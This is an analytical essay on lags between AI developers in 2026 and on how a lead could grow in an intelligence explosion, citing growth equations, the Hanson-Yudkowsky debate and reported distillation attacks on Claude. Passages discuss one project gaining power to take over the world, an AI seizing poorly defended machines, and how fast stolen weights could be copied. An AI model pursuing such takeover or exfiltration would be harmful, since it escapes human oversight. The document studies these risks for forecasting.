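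Kimi K3's distance from the leading models is less clear. On 35 tests whose results Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, measured its hacking ability. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the best closed models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Moonshot may have tuned the model to public tests, or the model may be weaker at hacking than at other work.

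Companies don't always release their best models. This may be the most serious problem for anyone worried about a breakout, because a laboratory would use its best private model to build the next one. On Epoch's scores, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was about three months behind the best public model in late May 2026. But Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected users could access. In April, UK AISI had counted Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities*, Mythos Preview scored 43 percent on a test of research mathematics, against 34 percent for Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic sold before Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, so the hidden lead lasted about two months.

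Followers have unreleased models too. The lag between what two companies actually have is

measured lag + time the leader holds its model back − time the follower holds its model back

If the measured lag is 93 days, and the leader keeps its best model private for 60 days while the follower does so for 30, the actual lag is 123 days. The 30-day deduction doesn't apply to users of open-weight models, because they have to wait until the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model.

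Even a public release date can be a poor guide to who had access to a model. Towards AI's *TAI #209* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and switched it off for everyone three days later, after an American export-control order. By Raschka's method, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December. That count starts on 9 June, although outsiders could use Fable 5 for only three days.

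A lag measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which may differ from the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. In Mozilla's figures, the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could, which is about 0.8 of a doubling. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they were at the open models' level about 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months earlier. For open models it doubles every 3.9 months, so at that rate they would reach the closed models' present level in about 0.8 × 3.9 = 3.1 months.

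By then the closed models would have improved as well. If both kept improving at these rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but they would never catch up if they improved only as fast as closed models. The eleven-month estimate is not very reliable, because a small change in either rate would alter it greatly. A follower four months behind may be about to overtake the leader or may have no prospect of doing so.

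### Whether lags have shrunk since 2024

Chinese developers are much closer than they were in early 2024. By Epoch's measure, they were 14 months behind in May 2024, and most measurements from 2026 are between two and eight months. It is less clear that open-weight models as a whole have gained on closed ones, because Meta's were already close in 2024. By Raschka's count, the lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. These figures show no clear trend.

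Other measurements disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. UK AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities fell from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 to between 4 and 7 months in mid-2026, while Epoch's average open-weight lag rose from three months to four. In May 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) described CAISI's results as showing that the gap had widened over time. Two months later, the reaction to Kimi K3 was very different. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said American officials and company leaders had been taking comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead.

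Kimi K3 narrowed the gap. Mozilla put it at 5 points on Epoch's index on 1 September, down from an average of 8 earlier in the year. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, the lag fell from about seven months to a little over four. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the same day, and the gap began to widen again.

Reports of a percentage gap in scores are harder to use, since the gap can shrink just because the leaders are nearing the maximum score, even if the lag in months stays the same. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the American lead in scores fell from between 10 and 15 percent over the previous year to 6 percent in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the lead at about 3 percent.

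Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, offer an explanation for the ups and downs in the lag. They divide the history of language models into three eras, in which progress came first from larger models, then from models that reason at length, and then from models that act as agents. A closed laboratory jumps ahead at the start of each era, and others work out what it did and catch up. They found that open models caught up in half the time in each new era. But they measured the time needed to match the era's first closed model, and the leader has usually improved by then, so the lag behind the leader could hardly change even as that time shrinks.

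The lag may soon grow again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that export controls on chips and tighter limits on copying from American models could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### How many developers are close

No single index has up-to-date figures for how far behind each developer is, so any count for December 2026 has to combine measurements from different tests and months.

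- **Within three months:** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Moonshot was inside this limit when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro and had just passed it by 3 December.
- **Within six months:** five developers, with the addition of Moonshot and Amazon. Meta would make six if it has kept up since May, when Epoch's scores put it about four months behind.
- **Within twelve months:** about nine, with the addition of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek's place rests on CAISI's test in April and Alibaba's on its scores in May, when it was between six and eight months behind. Elon Musk's company xAI may be a tenth, since its Grok 4 was about level with the best models in July 2025.

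According to NDTV, Alibaba ranked itself higher in July, claiming that its Qwen3.8 Max Preview was second only to Fable 5.

The list has grown mainly because more Chinese companies have joined it. When CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models as good as any open-weight model.

Counting these developers separately overstates their independence. Amazon and Google both own large stakes in Anthropic. The three developers closest to the front are all American, so the US government can give orders to all of them. The export-control order in June took two of the world's best models offline within a day.

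### Ranges for a forecast

The ranges below are judgments rather than calculations. Each should have about an 80% chance of containing the true lag if progress continues at roughly its 2026 pace. They are wider than the published figures because they allow for private models and for rivals that do better on public tests than on private ones.

| Rival | Lags measured in public models during 2026 | Range to carry forward | Single best guess |
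|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading laboratory | 0 to 3 months | 0 to 4 months | 1 month |
| The best Chinese developer | 2 to 8 months | 3 to 10 months | 6 months |
| Anyone able to run the largest open-weight models | 2 to 8 months | 3 to 11 months | 7 months |

The first range could reasonably extend below zero, because the laboratory with the best public model may not have the best private one. For cyber skills alone, users of open-weight models are probably 5 to 9 months behind. An attacker or defender limited to a home computer is probably about a year behind.

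## How a lead in time becomes a lead in ability

In late 2026 the best Chinese developer was probably about six months behind the leading AI system. The resulting gap in ability depends on how much the leader improved during those six months. A follower six months behind has about 71 percent of the leader's ability if ability doubles every year, but less than 2 percent if it doubles every month.

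A given lag would matter more in a takeoff if each doubling of ability came sooner than the last. Better AI can speed up the doublings by doing more research, but research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.

### Shulman's growth equation

Shulman put these two forces into one equation in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He was writing about uploads that improve their own software, but the equation fits any AI that does the research for its successors. Let s be a project's stock of knowledge, measured by the researcher-years it has spent on improving its design. Let h be the amount of computing hardware it has, and e the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project then has h × e researchers at work, and in a year they add h × e researcher-years to the stock. In symbols, the rate at which s grows is

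ds/dt = h × e(s)

The feedback occurs because e depends on s. Research makes the software more efficient, so the same computers can run more researchers, who do more research.

Shulman did not choose a formula for e. A simple one is

e = c × s^r

where c is a constant and r measures how well research pays off. If r is 1, doubling the total amount of research doubles the number of researchers each computer can run. If r is 2, it quadruples the number, and if r is one half, it raises it by only 41 percent. Putting this into Shulman's equation gives

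ds/dt = h × c × s^r

Shulman wrote that steady doubling would need a different e(s) for each amount of hardware, and that ten times as much hardware would set off an immediate explosion. Under this formula, however, ten times the hardware only moves a project along the same curve ten times as fast, so a decade of progress takes a year. That speedup could be disastrous for a follower, but it cannot make growth accelerate if r is too low.

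### Three cases for two equal projects

Suppose two projects have the same hardware and methods and share nothing, and one starts a few months after the other. The follower always has the ability the leader had that many months earlier. If s measures ability, dividing the equation by s gives the proportional growth rate, h × c × s^(r − 1). With a fixed lag, the leader's proportional lead in ability shrinks over time if this rate falls and grows if it rises.

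When r is below 1, the exponent r − 1 is negative, so the growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates. If r is one half, for example, knowledge grows as the square of the time since the project began. With a lag of four months, the leader has 2.25 times the follower's knowledge after one year but only 1.19 times after four years. The ratio keeps falling towards 1, although the gap measured in researcher-years keeps growing.

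When r is exactly 1, the growth rate never changes. If both projects double their ability every eight months, a four-month lag is half a doubling, so the leader is always 1.41 times as able as its rival.

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so more and more doublings fit into the same lag and the ratio grows without limit. The doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit in before some definite date, T. Solving the equation shows that ability is proportional to

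1 / (T − t)^(1 / (r − 1))

where t is the present date.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky joked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity", using "foom" to mean a runaway takeoff. This fits the case where r is below 1, because late investors lose little by waiting. Hanson replied that most fooms might then be slow, and asked for positive reasons to expect any particular one to be an exception. Evidence that r is above 1 for AI research would be such a reason.

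### A four-month lag in the simplest explosive case

The simplest explosive curve has r equal to 2, which makes ability proportional to 1/(T − t). A follower four months behind would reach infinite ability at T plus four months, so the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's is

(T − t + 4) / (T − t)

with time in months. The table sets the leader's ability to 1 when it has a year to go.

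| Time left before T | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 4 months | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 month | 12 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 1 week | 52 | 2.8 | 18 |

The lag is four months in every row. The follower makes no mistakes, and its ability more than triples between the first row and the third, but the leader's rises twelvefold. The gap is wider still in the number of researchers each project can run, which grows as the square of s in this case. The leader can run 1.8 times as many as the follower with a year to go and 25 times as many with a month to go.

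More hardware could make up for the lag. When the leader has four months left, the follower has eight, so the follower would finish first if it could run its research on more than twice as many computers as the leader. When the leader has one month left, the follower has five and would need more than five times as many. A government that plans to lend its data centres to the second-placed project should therefore do so early.

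Real limits would stop the curve before T. In this example each doubling takes half the remaining time, so the next one should take two weeks with a month to go and twelve hours with a day to go. Eventually a doubling would be due before the project's computers could finish the work it requires.

### Why the gap stops widening

AI improves in rounds, because somebody has to train and test a new system before it can help design the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of a round the *generation time*. He explains that if a round can never take less than, say, a week, ability cannot become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount, however large.

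The curve could reach T only if the length of each round shrank towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. Replacing the machines that print today's chips takes decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools contribute only a small part of its research ability. The gains from rewriting them would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

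Ord thinks it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. At first people do the research, and ability grows at a steady percentage rate. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over the research, until each round of improvement is about as short as it can get. After that, ability grows at a steady but much higher percentage rate, and it finally levels off near some ceiling.

A follower on the same path four months later would see the ratio rise during the acceleration, hold steady during the fast phase, and fall back towards 1 as it approached the ceiling too. The largest ratio depends mostly on how short the doubling time becomes:

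ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

| Shortest doubling time | Ratio for a lag of 1 month | 4 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 64 |
| Half a month | 4 | 256 | 4,096 |

These ratios hold only if the fastest growth lasts at least as long as the lag. If AI levels off after a hundredfold improvement, for example, the leader can never be more than a hundred times as able as a rival that has already reached the starting point.

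The minimum length of a round also differs from the shortest doubling time, because one round can double an AI's ability several times. If each round takes three months and makes the AI eight times as able, the doubling time is one month. A rival four months behind would then be one or two rounds behind, depending on the date, and the leader would be eight or 64 times as able.

### Bostrom's comparison with past races

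In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the usual lags between rival projects, as Hanson had done in 2008. He thought a takeoff lasting days would probably leave one project far ahead, one lasting decades would probably let rivals keep up, and one lasting months could do either. Past races for important technologies give a rough idea of the lags. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States did, but the United States launched a satellite less than four months after Sputnik.

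It is better to compare a rival's lag with the leader's doubling time at that stage than with the length of the whole takeoff, because much of the growth in an explosive takeoff comes near the end. On the curve in the example above, the leader takes 23 months to go from an ability of 0.5 to 12, and then about three weeks to go from 12 to 52. A rival four months behind can therefore be less safe in a two-year takeoff than it seems, because its lag is longer than the period when the leader gains most.

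### Kokotajlo's case for a slow takeoff with one winner

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument did not depend on explosive growth. He accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that several times in the last 300 years, one great power could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when navies had iron-hulled steamships.

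Kokotajlo reasoned that if a thirty-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough in a takeoff 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months in one 100 times faster. Technology companies often have leads of that length. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that even this kind of takeoff would leave one AI project able to take over the world if it chose.

He imagined several leading companies keeping their discoveries secret while still using everybody else's. One company is a year ahead of the next, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. He assumed a takeoff 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, however, which would make six months worth only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach his thirty-year mark only if the takeoff was at least 60 times as fast.

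He later found a different flaw. As *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains, he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times as fast, a project that is three years ahead needs ten times as many secret ideas to keep that lead. If its stock of secrets does not grow, its lead shrinks to less than four months.

In his new comparison, two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The cars represent two projects that make all their own discoveries, as in the three cases above. If the leader instead makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries and gets the rest from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

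A fast takeoff loses much of its danger if the leader's lead in time shrinks along with the doubling time. Suppose a three-year lead shrinks to 3.6 months while the doubling time falls from a year to 1.2 months. The leader is three doublings ahead both before and after the acceleration, so the takeoff has not increased its advantage. Whether the leader can pull further ahead therefore depends heavily on how well it can keep its methods secret. Kokotajlo still thought that one company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

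### Estimates of r and the length of an acceleration

Researchers have begun to estimate r from the history of AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review this work in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of computers stayed the same. Their r also measures gains in software relative to the growth in research that produced them, after allowing for duplicated work. Acceleration again requires r above 1.

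The main estimates cover three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, one as low as 0.38, and the third runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The estimates therefore point towards acceleration but are too uncertain to show that it would happen.

Chan and colleagues then calculate the pace of progress using average values. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, so after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

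On the same figures, a rival that followed the same path four months later would fall further behind. When the leader hands its research over to AI, its software is about 1.9 times as good as the rival's. Seventeen months later, the leader's software is about 370 times as good as it was at the handover, and the rival's is about 20 times as good as the leader's was at the handover. The leader's software is by then about 18 times as good as the rival's. If research got harder at about the same rate, reaching the tenfold pace would take about two and a half years with an r of 1.2 and about nine months with an r of 1.9.

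The estimates of r may be too high because they come from years when companies were also buying far more computers, and some software ideas, including the transformer, bring large gains only with a lot of computing power. The estimates may also be too low, since most leave out improvements made after a model's main training. Researchers have tested this kind of growth model mainly on industries that improve by a few percent a year, so applying it to a tenfold acceleration is a big extrapolation.

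### Computers, experiments and waiting

A laboratory that had automated its research would have plenty of workers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. This assumes that an expert AI researcher would need no more computing power than today's models.

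But those researchers would already be using the computers they would need for their experiments. Chan and colleagues found limited evidence that software alone cannot cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it might if small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Nobody has enough data to say which is true. If experiments have to grow, a large stock of chips would matter more than a head start of a few months, and a rival with more chips might overtake the leader.

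Training takes time as well as computers, and a single run can last three months or more. Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though it is unclear how much a model can be improved this way. Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI for years. Even so, an intelligence explosion is possible in principle if automation spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research.

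Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, used a simulation to study the time spent waiting for tests. An agent searched for useful discoveries among many candidates, most of them worthless, and spent a fixed time testing each guess. A more intelligent agent made better guesses but could not test them any faster. An agent nine times as likely to pick out the best guess finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times faster. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a physical laboratory, even an agent with perfect judgement took about 95 times as long to finish.

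The limit on speed partly follows from how Luuk set up the simulation. A very clever scientist might design one test that settles ten questions, or calculate the answer without a test. Luuk also accepts that the limits are weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. The simulation is more useful for judging what a leader could do with its AI in the physical world. A project 16 times ahead in software might still need months to turn that lead into new machines or medicines, and its rivals would be improving in the meantime.

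### What the laboratories have measured

Laboratories now publish figures on how much AI is speeding up their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks checking training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks writing complex code for running models.

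If agents did 46 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.85 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because the 46 percent covers only tasks of a certain length that OpenAI had given to agents, or larger, because AI helps people with the work they do themselves. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company had many more computers by then, which makes the agents' contribution hard to separate. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once.

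The agents are also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day. In Shulman's terms, a follower with the same software but less hardware would get less of the acceleration.

Google was more cautious in October. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of the same name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal measure of ability had been rising at a steady rate.

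The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that this meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true. AI can do much of the work while computers or training time still limit the pace, and a company can release models more often without making more progress per year.

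The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. Chan and colleagues report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when AI capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In November the company said that it might soon meet this threshold.

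Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She relied on the public report of an investigation by her colleagues at METR, who had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but she had not worked on the project. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether r is above 1. A single doubling of the pace doesn't show that it is, because AI could make research twice as fast once and then leave it at that speed.

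Doubling the pace of both projects would still matter for a follower, because if the lag in time stayed the same, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's would be squared. If ability doubles every 4.5 months, a four-month lead makes the leader about 1.9 times as capable as the follower. At twice the speed, the same lead makes it about 3.4 times as capable.

If Anthropic has doubled its pace and Google has not sped up, the gap between them should be growing. But Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied in public models in November, so either OpenAI has sped up by a similar amount, or the effect of Anthropic's speedup is still mostly in models it has not released.

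### Errors in reading a lag or a curve

A rival can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. If it stays four months behind for two years while the doubling time falls from eight months to two, the leader goes from 1.4 times as able as the rival to four times as able. The most common error is to see the constant lag and conclude that the balance of power has not changed.

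Extending an explosive curve until it gives the ratio one wants is just as wrong. On the last day before T, the equation for r equal to 2 puts the leader at more than a hundred times the ability of a follower four months behind. A forecast that uses that number should explain how an AI could double its ability in half a day. Any forecast needs a shortest doubling time and a ceiling on ability, even if both are guesses.

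Accelerating growth does not prove that there is a T, either. Ord gives the example of an AI whose ability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the next. If this continued, its ability would not become infinite at any finite date. Even so, any growth that keeps accelerating makes a fixed lag more serious. In Ord's example, the leader would be about 5 times as able as a follower four months behind after six months, and about 55 times as able after a year.

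Ratios also depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved by a fairly steady number of rating points a year, but each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of winning. Epoch AI's index had likewise been rising by about 14 points a year, so a four-month lag is just under 5 points. Dividing a score of 174 by one of 169 and calling the leader 3 percent more able would be meaningless. The ratios in this section compare countable quantities, such as how many AI researchers a project can run on the same computers.

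Papers also use r for different things. In Ord's equation, r is the exponent on ability, while Chan and colleagues define it as a ratio of two other exponents. Both come to about 1.39 with Chan and colleagues' average figures, but only because one of those two exponents happens to be close to 1. The threshold is 1 in both versions, but the same value above 1 can imply different speeds.

The published lag would also be slow to reveal a breakout. Analysts usually measure it by finding how long ago the leader had the rival's current score. Suppose the leader doubles its pace and a rival four months behind does not. For the next four months, the rival passes levels the leader reached before speeding up, so the measured lag stays at four months. By then, the rival would need eight months at its own pace to reach the leader's current level. The gap in scores starts to grow on the first day, so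 that gap and the leader's own rate of progress are better measures to watch for a breakout.

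## How fast rivals can copy, buy or steal what the leader has

Followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff, buy its products, train their own models on its models' answers, and sometimes steal from it. The growth curves for two equal projects did not include any of this help. How much it matters depends on how quickly followers can use what they get to improve their own abilities, and on whether the leader can stop them.

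### What widens or narrows a gap

Early in the 2008 debate, Hanson asked what determines whether the best product in a market is much better than the others or only slightly better. His examples were lawnmowers and mobile phones, but he meant the answer to cover any large innovation. Yudkowsky accepted all the factors Hanson listed and suggested more. The table sorts most of their factors into four groups.

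| Group | Hanson: widens the gap | Hanson: narrows the gap | Yudkowsky's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Unequal resources; wins that make the next win easier; prizes that are cheap to seize and defend; long effort before anyone compares results | Competitors that need inputs from one another | Output that quickly becomes an input (widens); resources that only one competitor can use (widens) |
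| Design | Quality that depends on a few crucial choices | Many niches, so that several designs survive | Very different designs (widens); winners that split into separate competitors (narrows) |
| Information | | Leaks; shared standards that make leaks usable | Shared values and smooth payoffs, which encourage sharing (narrows) |
| Rules | Laws that prevent sharing | Anti-trust action | Binding deals to share the proceeds (narrows); competitors that don't want to dominate (narrows) |

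Some factors have opposing effects. With more competitors, the best one has a smaller lead over the second best but a larger lead over the average. If ability follows a bell curve, the better of two competitors leads the other by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, while the best of ten leads the runner-up by only 0.54 but leads the average competitor by 1.54, up from 0.56 with two. A firm that owns a large stake in a rival, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic, exchanges more information with it but also minds less if it wins.

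Hanson credited leakage with spreading farming and industry, but such leakage had not always existed. The ancestor of all present life seems to have eliminated every other form of life without a trace. Hanson thought shared standards had since made leaks easier to use.

Yudkowsky put most weight on wins that lead to further wins and on output that becomes input. He also pointed out that any number of competitors can use the same design, but not the same computer. An AI that took over the world's poorly defended machines could defend them against other AIs.

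He also expected AI projects to share less than scientists usually do. Engelbart could share the mouse with other researchers because they wanted much the same things and nobody was racing for a single huge prize. The mouse spread across the world, and Engelbart captured very little of its value. A project that thinks it is about to win everything has a much stronger reason to keep its inventions to itself.

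### Whether AIs can trade what they have learned

Even willing partners might find it hard to share what their AIs have learned. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that someone writing a chess program could get a database of old games but could not buy a ready-made understanding of chess and plug it in, so each new program had to learn from the raw games again.

He imagined two AIs with identical code that both see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds other ideas on top of it, so the two are soon thinking in different languages. To exchange thoughts, they would need another language designed for that. AIs with different designs would find this harder still. They would also struggle to trade improvements to their own code, because changing its own program is easier for an AI than adapting the change for a buyer that works differently.

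AIs that understood the theory behind an improvement could rebuild it. But Yudkowsky thought such AIs would already be able to do AI research, so the takeoff would have started. Until then, he expected each AI's improvements to stay within that AI and build on one another. He made an exception for AIs that somebody had deliberately built alike.

Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that most technologies start in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on one. Early inventors built steam cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Once people learn what works, compatibility becomes valuable, and firms that stick to odd standards fall behind. Hanson was not surprised that visionaries at AI conferences had incompatible designs, but he said commercial developers try much harder to make theirs compatible. Groups that share could also build up the knowledge he thought AI would need. He called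 it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

Designs did converge, as Hanson expected, but training on raw data worked far better than he thought it would.

Yudkowsky's barrier exists in a narrow sense. Nobody can copy just the knowledge of chemistry from one company's model into another's. Developers can sometimes combine the weights of models adapted from the same original, but he allowed for that exception. He didn't anticipate that models could mostly avoid the barrier by training on the answers, explanations and computer code that other models write. Ordinary language turned out to work well enough as the common language that his two AIs lacked.

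During the debate, Hanson said he expected any sudden jump in growth to be worldwide unless the barriers to sharing were more like those between humans and chimpanzees than those around farming or industry. Hunters could learn to farm by watching farmers, whereas chimpanzees could not learn language by watching humans. Today's AI developers, like the hunters, can learn by watching their rivals.

This could change as AIs do more of the work. J. Storrs Hall's paper *Engineering Utopia* argues that even a self-improving AI should specialise and buy the rest of what it needs, because everyone else is improving too. The writer Magnus Vinding holds that an AI would need people because much of what keeps an economy running is not written down. *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, an essay on Hall's argument, replies that such know-how is largely pattern recognition, which AI is good at learning.

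Hall expected fast AIs to end up trading mainly with each other. To a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human's, a task that seems to take another AI an hour would seem to take a human about six weeks. In his scenario, AIs grow from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to 5 billion in a decade, doubling about every seven months. Trade might then keep the AIs roughly equal to one another while people fell far behind all of them. A human organisation could keep up only if it had AIs of its own and could still control them.

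### How abilities spread between developers today

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but competitors can distill those models too. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

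Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. The developers mostly wanted to copy Claude's skill at programming, using tools and working through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, in order to train its own model with the grades, and asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind finished answers.

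Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model. A follower can therefore start distilling a model almost as soon as the leader releases it, although the follower still has to train on the data it collects.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has reasons to emphasise the threat. It also does not say how much ability the three developers gained. If the average exchange was 5,000 tokens long, they collected about 80 billion tokens, while a large model trains on tens of trillions. That could be enough to teach a capable model new skills, but not to build one from scratch. A country without a good model and many chips could do little with the same data.

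The practice seems to be widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). It found organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output, partly to make up for having fewer chips.

Open weights spread ability more completely, since anyone with enough hardware can run the model on the day it comes out. But they mostly spread the abilities of models that trail the leaders. On 1 September 2026, according to Mozilla, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open or about to be. Weights also don't show how to make a better model, and none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data.

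Rivals can gain some of the knowledge they lack by hiring the leader's staff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observed that talent was still moving between leading laboratories and between countries. They took this, along with the many open-weight models near the frontier, as evidence that no real race was under way. If they are right, the current movement of people and models is a poor guide to how fast rivals could catch up during a takeoff, because governments and companies would try to stop it once they believed a race had begun.

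A thief who gets a model's weights gets everything the model can do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three, and thought it very unlikely that a rushed effort of a few months could raise them to four or five. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A connection of one gigabit a second could copy it in a little over six hours, though a careful thief would go more slowly to avoid attention.

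Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded that a huge lead is unlikely as long as states can steal model weights. That conclusion holds only if the thief also has the chips to run the model and people who can improve it. They add that advancing the frontier may be harder than catching up, because computing power and data have diminishing returns. A run of new discoveries about training could instead make catching up harder.

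### Smooth ground, steep slopes and cliffs

In comments under Hanson's post *Total Tech Wars*, Yudkowsky distinguishes between smooth, steep and cliff-edged progress. If progress is smooth, nobody can dominate even if competitors don't share their advances. If it is steep, sharing keeps the competitors close together, because the leader then contributes only a small part of the progress. If there are cliffs, sharing fails, and one member could also leave the group, keep its own advances private and go on reading what the others publish.

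He expected progress in nanotechnology to be difficult because he thought automation would be gradual, debugging would be laborious, and many laboratories would depend on one another's results.

He classed AI as a cliff because its gains feed back into its own development faster, there may be a hardware overhang, a few insights could open larger gaps between projects, and those projects would find it harder to trade.

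Hanson had objected that expectations alone can turn any technology into a winner-take-all contest. He accepted that the shape of the landscape might make AI a special case, but he had not yet seen evidence that it did.

Yudkowsky answered that expectations can decide the outcome only where AI capability rises steeply and sharing makes the difference. The logic seems right, but it doesn't show that AI capability does rise that steeply. Two of his reasons look weaker now, since the leading projects use similar designs and learn from one another's models. The other two look stronger, because a new method would have far more computing power to use and AI does a growing share of AI research.

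AI progress up to 2026 looks fast rather than sudden, because followers have matched each advance within months. Hanson's warning is most useful when rivals can keep up like this. He warns that if every developer starts to treat AI as a war and hides its methods, the secrecy could itself produce the runaway winner they fear. But years of progress that rivals could match don't rule out a sudden jump later.

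### Adding leakage to the growth equation

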